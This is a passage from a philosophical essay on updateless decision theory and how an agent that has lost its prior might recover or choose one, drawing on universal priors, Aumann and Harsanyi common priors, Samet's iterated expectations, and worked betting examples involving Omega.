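| Tails, $6,000 in the envelope | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Heads | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ex ante value of handing it over | $500 | −$750 |

Adopting S gives the agent a single standard for all worlds but requires it to change its mind about the envelope without learning anything about it. The change would also affect everyday choices. The woman looking for her letter might have to open a different drawer first because its contents were easier to describe. If part of what she knows came from experiences she has forgotten or can't put into words, S conditioned on E will leave that out.

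Splicing doesn't change everyday choices, because conditioning the spliced prior on E gives back Q. But the odds between a surviving world and a ruled-out one come from neither source. In the example, S makes the $1,000 world twice as likely as heads, while the splice makes them equally likely, and the agent may never have held either view.

The result of the splice also depends on when the agent makes it. If the agent opens the envelope, finds $1,000 and splices again, the $6,000 world is ruled out, so its weight comes from S and falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The agent's ranking of policies can change as it learns, as with the second version of Meacham's rule, unless the agent keeps a record of the first splice.

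### What a computer can calculate

No program can calculate the universal prior. Finding every program that prints a given world requires knowing which programs will eventually finish, and there is no general method for that. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a world's total whenever a program p prints it. These totals never decrease, but the odds between two worlds can move in either direction as more programs finish.

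Suppose that after a minute the agent has found a 30-bit program for tails and a 40-bit program for heads. The odds against heads are about 1,000 to 1, so it should refuse to pay Omega. After an hour it finds a 32-bit program for heads, which cuts the odds to 4 to 1, so it should pay. The next day it finds a 22-bit program for tails and should refuse again. Sterkenburg points out that a universal predictor's probabilities are computable only in the limit, and that a later approximation isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than an earlier one.

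Small weights are affected most. If the only short program for a world runs slowly, the world's total may stay at zero until long after the agent has to decide. A variant of an argument by Hilary Putnam shows that every computable substitute for the universal prior gives far too little probability to some simple sequence. Each symbol in this sequence is a 0 or 1 to which the substitute gives a probability of at most one half, given the symbols before it. The substitute therefore gives the first seven symbols a probability of at most 1/128, and this limit halves with each further symbol. Yet a program of fixed length can generate the sequence forever, since it needs only the substitute and the rule for choosing symbols.

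Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that computable approximations to universal priors need not converge with one another, which undermines the usual defence of the choice of machine. Supporters say that universal priors converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations can stand in for them.

The universal prior also leaves out any world that no computer could generate. *Probabilities are not the right concept* cites Wei Dai's example of trustworthy aliens who say they have a device that can tell whether any given program will ever finish. A prior restricted to computable worlds gives their claim zero probability. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai argues that an agent built to maximise expected utility with a universal prior could never realise that the prior was wrong.

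### Recovering a prior or choosing a new one

Whether an agent that uses simplicity can recover its prior depends partly on *Uniqueness*, the thesis that a body of evidence fixes a single rational credence in each proposition. According to *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, E. T. Jaynes held a view of this kind, believing that only one prior is correct for a given state of partial information. If so, an agent that was rational before the toss had that prior, and it can recover its old credence by working out what it should have believed. But Uniqueness does not imply that the correct prior is a simplicity prior, or determine which machine to use.

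Many Bayesians reject Uniqueness. On the view that Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rationality requires coherent beliefs and conditioning but does not constrain the prior. A rational agent's old prior could then differ from the simplicity prior. An agent that switches to the simplicity prior may pay Omega even if its old prior favoured refusing, just as it may after revising one of Levi's commitments.

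Solomonoff did not want to remove this subjectivity. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) reports that he found an objective machine and dismissed it because it contained no prior information. The paper suggests that one can read the reference machine as encoding what the observer already knows. On that reading, an agent that used a simplicity prior can recover that prior only if it still knows which machine it used. A record of the machine would be very compact, since one finite description determines the weight of every world. The paper proposes the universe as the reference machine. That choice seems likely to favour the world the agent has learned it is in, even when the agent is trying to weigh worlds it has ruled out.

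A defender of simplicity can answer that the agent's old prior does not matter. If an updateless agent should use the prior that anyone without evidence ought to have, as on one of Meacham's readings, then replacing a poor prior with a good one is an improvement. This position is reasonable, but it gives up on recovering the old prior, and it still needs an argument for choosing one machine over another that is accurate to within a few bits.

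Dai raised the same difficulty in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a 2009 post. He wrote that a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but a universal prior contains information about which machine it uses, and it is unclear where that information came from. He considered four interpretations of prior weights and leaned towards the one in which they measure how much an agent cares about each possible world, because people may care about whatever they like. One commenter asked why he shouldn't then care most about worlds where everything goes his way. Someone replied by asking whether the commenter would really put all his money into lottery tickets, and suggested that if not, he might already care more about simple worlds.

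On this interpretation, an agent that has lost its weights has lost part of its preferences. A world's short description is evidence about those weights only if the agent cared more about simple worlds. Dai has since said that he isn't sure the prior is subjective, and that working out the nature of our priors and what they should contain is part of the overall project of philosophy.

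## Common priors and other conventions

An agent that has lost its prior could also turn to other people. Someone who hasn't yet learned how the coin landed may still have a probability for heads, and a group could agree on a probability even if none of its members remembers one. Game theorists have long argued over a related idea, that people who disagree started from a *common prior* and differ only because they learned different things.

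### A prior stage that may never have existed

John Harsanyi introduced this device in 1967 and 1968 to analyse games whose players don't know one another's preferences or beliefs. He imagined an earlier stage at which chance assigns each player a "type", which fixes what that player wants and believes. All the players know the probabilities of the different types, and each then learns only their own type. Someone who is unsure about an opponent can then reason like a card player who hasn't seen the other hand. Harsanyi also held that rational people's probabilities should differ only where their information does. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) sets out this view, which economists call the Harsanyi doctrine.

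Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, asked what the earlier stage is supposed to be. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, explains the two readings Gul considered. On the first, the stage was a real earlier time, and assuming a common prior means making the strong factual claim that everyone had the same probabilities at that time and knew this about each other. On the second, the model only describes what the players believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. The prior is then an artefact of the notation, and it makes no sense to ask whether the players share it.

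Aumann replied that the stage can be hypothetical, because axiomatic arguments often depend on "artificial situations that never existed". He offered a proof from two assumptions: people with the same information have the same probabilities, and they condition when they learn more. By the first assumption, two players who know nothing agree. If each then learns something and conditions on it, their beliefs still come from the same starting point, so they have a common prior. Hédoin objects that the first assumption is just the Harsanyi doctrine again, and that the proof won't persuade anyone who doubts it. That seems right. Aumann's reply shows that a common prior can be useful even if nobody ever held it, but an agent looking for its own old prior needs the one it actually held.

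In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) answer Gul without appealing to an earlier stage. They say that two people have a common prior exactly when there is no aspect of their beliefs on which they "agree to disagree". Two people agree to disagree when a difference between their beliefs is *common knowledge*, meaning that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on.

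They illustrate this with an example of Gul's. Carl knows whether it is raining, and Dora doesn't. There are four worlds, and it rains in the first two. Carl can't tell world 1 from world 2, or world 3 from world 4, and gives the two worlds in each pair equal probability. Dora can't tell world 1 from world 3, and gives them 0.4 and 0.6. She also can't tell world 2 from world 4, and gives them 0.5 each. If they had a common prior, it would make worlds 1 and 2 equally likely (by Carl's odds), worlds 2 and 4 equally likely (by Dora's), and worlds 4 and 3 equally likely (by Carl's again). Worlds 1 and 3 would then be equally likely too, but Dora gives them 0.4 and 0.6, so Carl and Dora have no common prior.

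Bonanno and Nehring use a bet to show what Carl and Dora disagree about, which is hard to see because no uncertain event has a probability that is common knowledge between them. A ticket pays nothing in world 1, $22 in world 2, $20 in world 3 and $2 in world 4. Whatever each has learned, Carl expects it to pay $11 and Dora expects it to pay $12. He could sell it to her for $11.50, and it would be common knowledge that both expected to gain.

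*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short proof that a group has a common prior if and only if there is no bet among its members that all of them always expect to profit from, whatever they have learned. The proof starts from the set of priors that each person could have had. This set contains every weighted average of the person's possible posteriors, so those posteriors alone don't determine the weights. A common prior must lie in everyone's set, which can rule out many priors.

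### Asking someone who hasn't seen the coin

Suppose Ann and Ben have a common prior over three worlds: tails has probability 0.5, heads with the usual mugger 0.3, and heads with the anti-mugger 0.2. Ann sees the coin land tails and overwrites her prior. Ben doesn't see the coin, but he learns that there is no anti-mugger. Each knows what sort of thing the other has learned.

| | Tails | Mugger | Anti-mugger |
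| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann now | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann, if she had seen heads | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Ben now | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Ben, if he had learned of an anti-mugger | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ann has lost the odds of tails against the mugger, but Ben still puts them at 5 to 3. She also needs the odds of the mugger against the anti-mugger, which were part of what she would have believed on heads. If she has lost those as well, Ben can supply them, because he thinks the coin may have landed heads and knows that Ann would then put the odds at 3 to 2. Combining the two ratios gives 5 to 3 to 2, which is the common prior. *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) uses chains of this kind, in which the links can come from different people's beliefs instead of from one agent's responses to different evidence.

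Ann can also get the ex ante value of paying without working out the prior. In *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, Samet (1998) describes asking Eve what return she expects on IBM stock, then asking Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, then asking Eve what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. He proves that the answers always converge. If Eve and Adam have a common prior, the answers converge to the expected return under that prior, whoever answers first.

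Ann and Ben can estimate the value of the policy of paying Omega instead of the value of the stock. The policy brings −$100 on tails. On heads, it brings $10,000 with the mugger and −$10,000 with the anti-mugger. The coin lands tails, so Ann's first answer is −$100. On heads it would have been $2,000. Ben doesn't know which answer she gave, so he expects 5/8 × (−100) + 3/8 × 2,000 = $687.50. In the next round, Ann says what she expects Ben to have said.

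| Round | Ann's answer | Her answer if she had seen heads | Ben's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −$100.00 | $2,000.00 | $687.50 |
| 2 | $687.50 | $1,212.50 | $884.38 |
| 3 | $884.38 | $1,015.63 | $933.59 |
| 4 | $933.59 | $966.41 | $945.90 |

The answers approach $950, the value of paying under the common prior. If Ben goes first, he says $3,687.50, and his later answers fall to $1,634.38 and $1,121.09, also approaching $950.

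Ann has to ask Ben for the odds before she tells him how the coin landed, because he would condition on the news and lose them too. If Omega had announced the result to both of them, it would be common knowledge that the coin landed tails. Samet shows that there is at most one common prior within each set of worlds that common knowledge leaves open, but that the relative weights of different sets can be anything. Tails would then be in a set of its own, and Ann could not recover its weight relative to heads by asking questions. Samet's results also require each person to give the actual world nonzero probability, so they don't apply unchanged if Ben has mistakenly ruled that world out.

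The calculation depends on Ann having started from the same prior as Ben. If her own prior was 0.96 for tails, 0.024 for the mugger and 0.016 for the anti-mugger, she would still have put the odds of the mugger against the anti-mugger at 3 to 2 after seeing heads. Every entry in the first table would be the same, and asking Ben would lead her to pay, even though paying was worth −$16 by her own prior.

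We can't detect the mistake from Ann and Ben's beliefs, because their information overlaps only as much as it must to connect all the worlds. Hellman and Samet prove that in such cases, beliefs always fit some common prior if each person gives positive probability to every world their information leaves open. Carl and Dora's information overlaps more and forms a loop, and in such cases most beliefs fit no common prior. Adding a third person who could compare tails with the anti-mugger would allow a similar test of Ann and Ben's beliefs, though passing it wouldn't show that Ann ever held the prior.

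### What depends on a common prior

Much of game theory and the economics of information uses the same assumption. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* proves that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Samet's chain of questions gives a quick proof. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4, a chain that starts with Ann stays at 0.7 and one that starts with Ben stays at 0.4. With a common prior, both chains would have to converge to the same value.

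Similar reasoning leads to theorems that people with a common prior should not trade merely because they have different information, since an offer to sell reveals something about what the seller knows. But Hédoin points out that people in financial markets trade because they disagree about what assets will earn. Aumann wrote that there was no evidence, or even argument, that people could knowingly hold different priors. Hédoin finds this surprising and mentions sports betting. Bettors often have different information, so this example isn't decisive, but it is hard to believe that different information explains every bet.

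Aumann also used a common prior to predict how rational people will play games. Hédoin illustrates this with a game in which Ann and Ben can each yield or push. If both yield, they get 4 each. If one pushes and the other yields, the one who pushes gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both push, they get nothing. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than "both push", each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player what to do. Someone told to push knows that the other will yield, and prefers 5 to 4. Someone told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or push, and expects 2.5 from either move. Neither gains by disobeying, and on average each gets about 3.3. Aumann proved that rational players with a common prior will always act as if they had some mediator of this kind, but this conclusion doesn't follow without a common prior.

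Harsanyi thought that rationality could supply the common prior, through principles such as simplicity and indifference. Hédoin answers that this can't work for events that depend on what other people do. Ann should use Harsanyi's principles to predict Ben only if she thinks that Ben uses them too, and their being rational doesn't guarantee that. Hédoin is more sympathetic to the economist Herbert Gintis, who calls common priors the "product of common culture". On that view, a common prior is a convention, much like driving on the same side of the road.

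### Choosing a prior after the toss

If a common prior is a convention, Ann could adopt one now without asking what she used to believe. The easiest convention is to accept whatever odds the predictor announces. Nesov's Omega never lies and says the coin is fair, so Ann uses 0.5 and pays. This rule would also settle some cases that symmetry could not. In the prime number game, if Omega tells her to use odds of 3 in 230, she doesn't have to decide how much mathematics to set aside, and she pays. But the rule doesn't cover the anti-mugger unless Omega gives odds on that too, and it is useless with a predictor that might lie.

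A group could also agree on a *reference prior* for all its members to use. Governments made a similar agreement in 1884, when they chose Greenwich as the line of zero longitude. Paris would have been equally correct, but navigators benefited from using the same line. Likewise, a group that favoured simple worlds could name one reference machine, which would remove the seven bits of freedom that can reverse Ann's choice.

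Unlike a navigator, Ann already knows how the coin landed. She could pick any reference prior that gives heads a probability below 1/101, refuse to pay the $100, and claim to have followed the policy with the highest ex ante value. But if she would always pick a prior that suited her, her real policy is to refuse, whatever prior she cites, and a reliable Omega would have predicted this and paid her nothing on heads. To avoid this, the group would have to agree on the prior before the toss, or leave the choice to people who don't know the result.

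Moral philosophers have used imagined ignorance to counter the same kind of bias. Harsanyi proposed that people judge a society as if they were equally likely to be anyone in it, which leads them to favour the highest average utility. John Rawls described an *original position*, in which people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they will be. He argued that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to being any particular person and would protect the worst off. Hédoin notes that Harsanyi argued for common priors in much the same way. In both arguments, people have nothing left to disagree about once their private information is gone.

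Suppose we treat Ann on heads and Ann on tails as two people behind such a veil. Harsanyi's method gives her an equal chance of being either, so paying is worth $4,950. Protecting whoever is worse off favours refusing, because paying leaves Ann on tails $100 poorer and refusing leaves nobody poorer. (Rawls meant his argument to apply to the basic institutions of a society, not to single bets.) Ann would therefore have to choose between the two versions of the veil, already knowing that the second would save her $100.

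Harsanyi's version also gives 0.5 no matter how biased the coin was. If heads had a chance of 0.001, he would still have Ann pay, although the policy loses $89.90 on average. Equal chances make sense for the members of a society, since all of them exist and each counts once. But only one of the two Anns exists, and Ann is trying to find out how likely each was to exist. She could fix this by hiding only the result of the toss and keeping the coin's known chance, but then the number would come from that chance, and the veil would add nothing. Bonanno and Nehring mention a related complaint by Ken Binmore and Adam Brandenburger, who found it implausible to explain common priors by a veil of ignorance that no one was ever behind.

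### When a shared answer matters more than a true one

A defender of conventions can reply that a group often needs its members to share a prior more than it needs them to have the right one. Suppose that on tails, Omega asks Ann and Ben for $100 each, and each can put the money in a red or a blue envelope. On heads, Omega pays them only if it predicted that both would pay on tails and choose the same colour. There are two heads worlds. In the "red" world, matching on red earns them $10,000 each and matching on blue $6,000 each. In the "blue" world, these prizes are reversed.

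Ann and Ben both once gave tails a probability of 0.5. Ann gave the red world 0.3 and the blue world 0.2, while Ben gave the red world 0.2 and the blue world 0.3.

| What they do | Ex ante value to Ann, by her prior | Ex ante value to Ben, by his prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose red | $4,150 | $3,750 |
| Both choose blue | $3,750 | $4,150 |
| Ann chooses red, Ben blue | −$50 | −$50 |

If both have perfect records and each picks the colour their own prior favours, they fail to match. Using Ben's prior instead of her own would cost Ann $400, while failing to match costs her $4,200. If they have both forgotten their priors, they can still do well by agreeing on any prior that favours one colour.

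This is a good reason for Ann and Ben to adopt a convention, but it doesn't apply to Nesov's game, where Ann has no partner whose choice she needs to match. Omega only has to predict what she will do, and it can predict a refuser as easily as a payer. If paying is best under a reference prior but refusing was best under her old one, she gets nothing in return for switching.

Meacham suggests a way to coordinate that relies on a true prior instead of a convention. In a footnote he extends his cohesive rule from one agent to everyone. A *global comprehensive strategy*, which I'll write as g, gives every possible agent a complete set of instructions. Its value is

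the sum over candidates i of cr(oupᵢ) × [the sum over worlds w of oupᵢ(w : g) × u(w)].

This has the same form as the second version of Meacham's rule for one agent, except that each oupᵢ is a candidate for a single objective ur-prior, not for the agent's own initial credences. Everyone then performs the act that the best global strategy assigns to them. Meacham uses an objective ur-prior so that he doesn't have to decide whose prior to use. With this ur-prior, Ann doesn't need her old prior, so losing it does her no harm.

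But Meacham's rule makes sense only if there is one objective ur-prior, which many Bayesians deny. Even if there is one, people may be unsure what it is. Suppose Ann and Ben both want to maximise their total winnings, and know that the objective ur-prior is either Ann's old prior or Ben's. If each is 60 percent confident that it is their own, Ann works out that the best global strategy is for both to choose red, while Ben works out that it is for both to choose blue. Their choices then fail to match, even though both follow the rule correctly.

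Choosing in an updateless way doesn't solve this problem either, and can make it worse. Suppose Ann and Ben play the earlier game, in which each player can yield or push, but without a mediator. Ann's prior gives a 90 percent chance that Ben will yield to anyone whose policy is always to push and will push against everyone else, and a 10 percent chance that he will push whatever she does. Always pushing is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her, and always yielding is worth 1. Ben has the same prior about Ann, so both push and both get nothing.

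An agent that acts on its updated beliefs would yield on learning that the other agent was certain to push, but an updateless agent may still push. Even if Ann and Ben each had a perfect record of their prior and followed it exactly, they would do worse than if they had agreed beforehand to obey a mediator.
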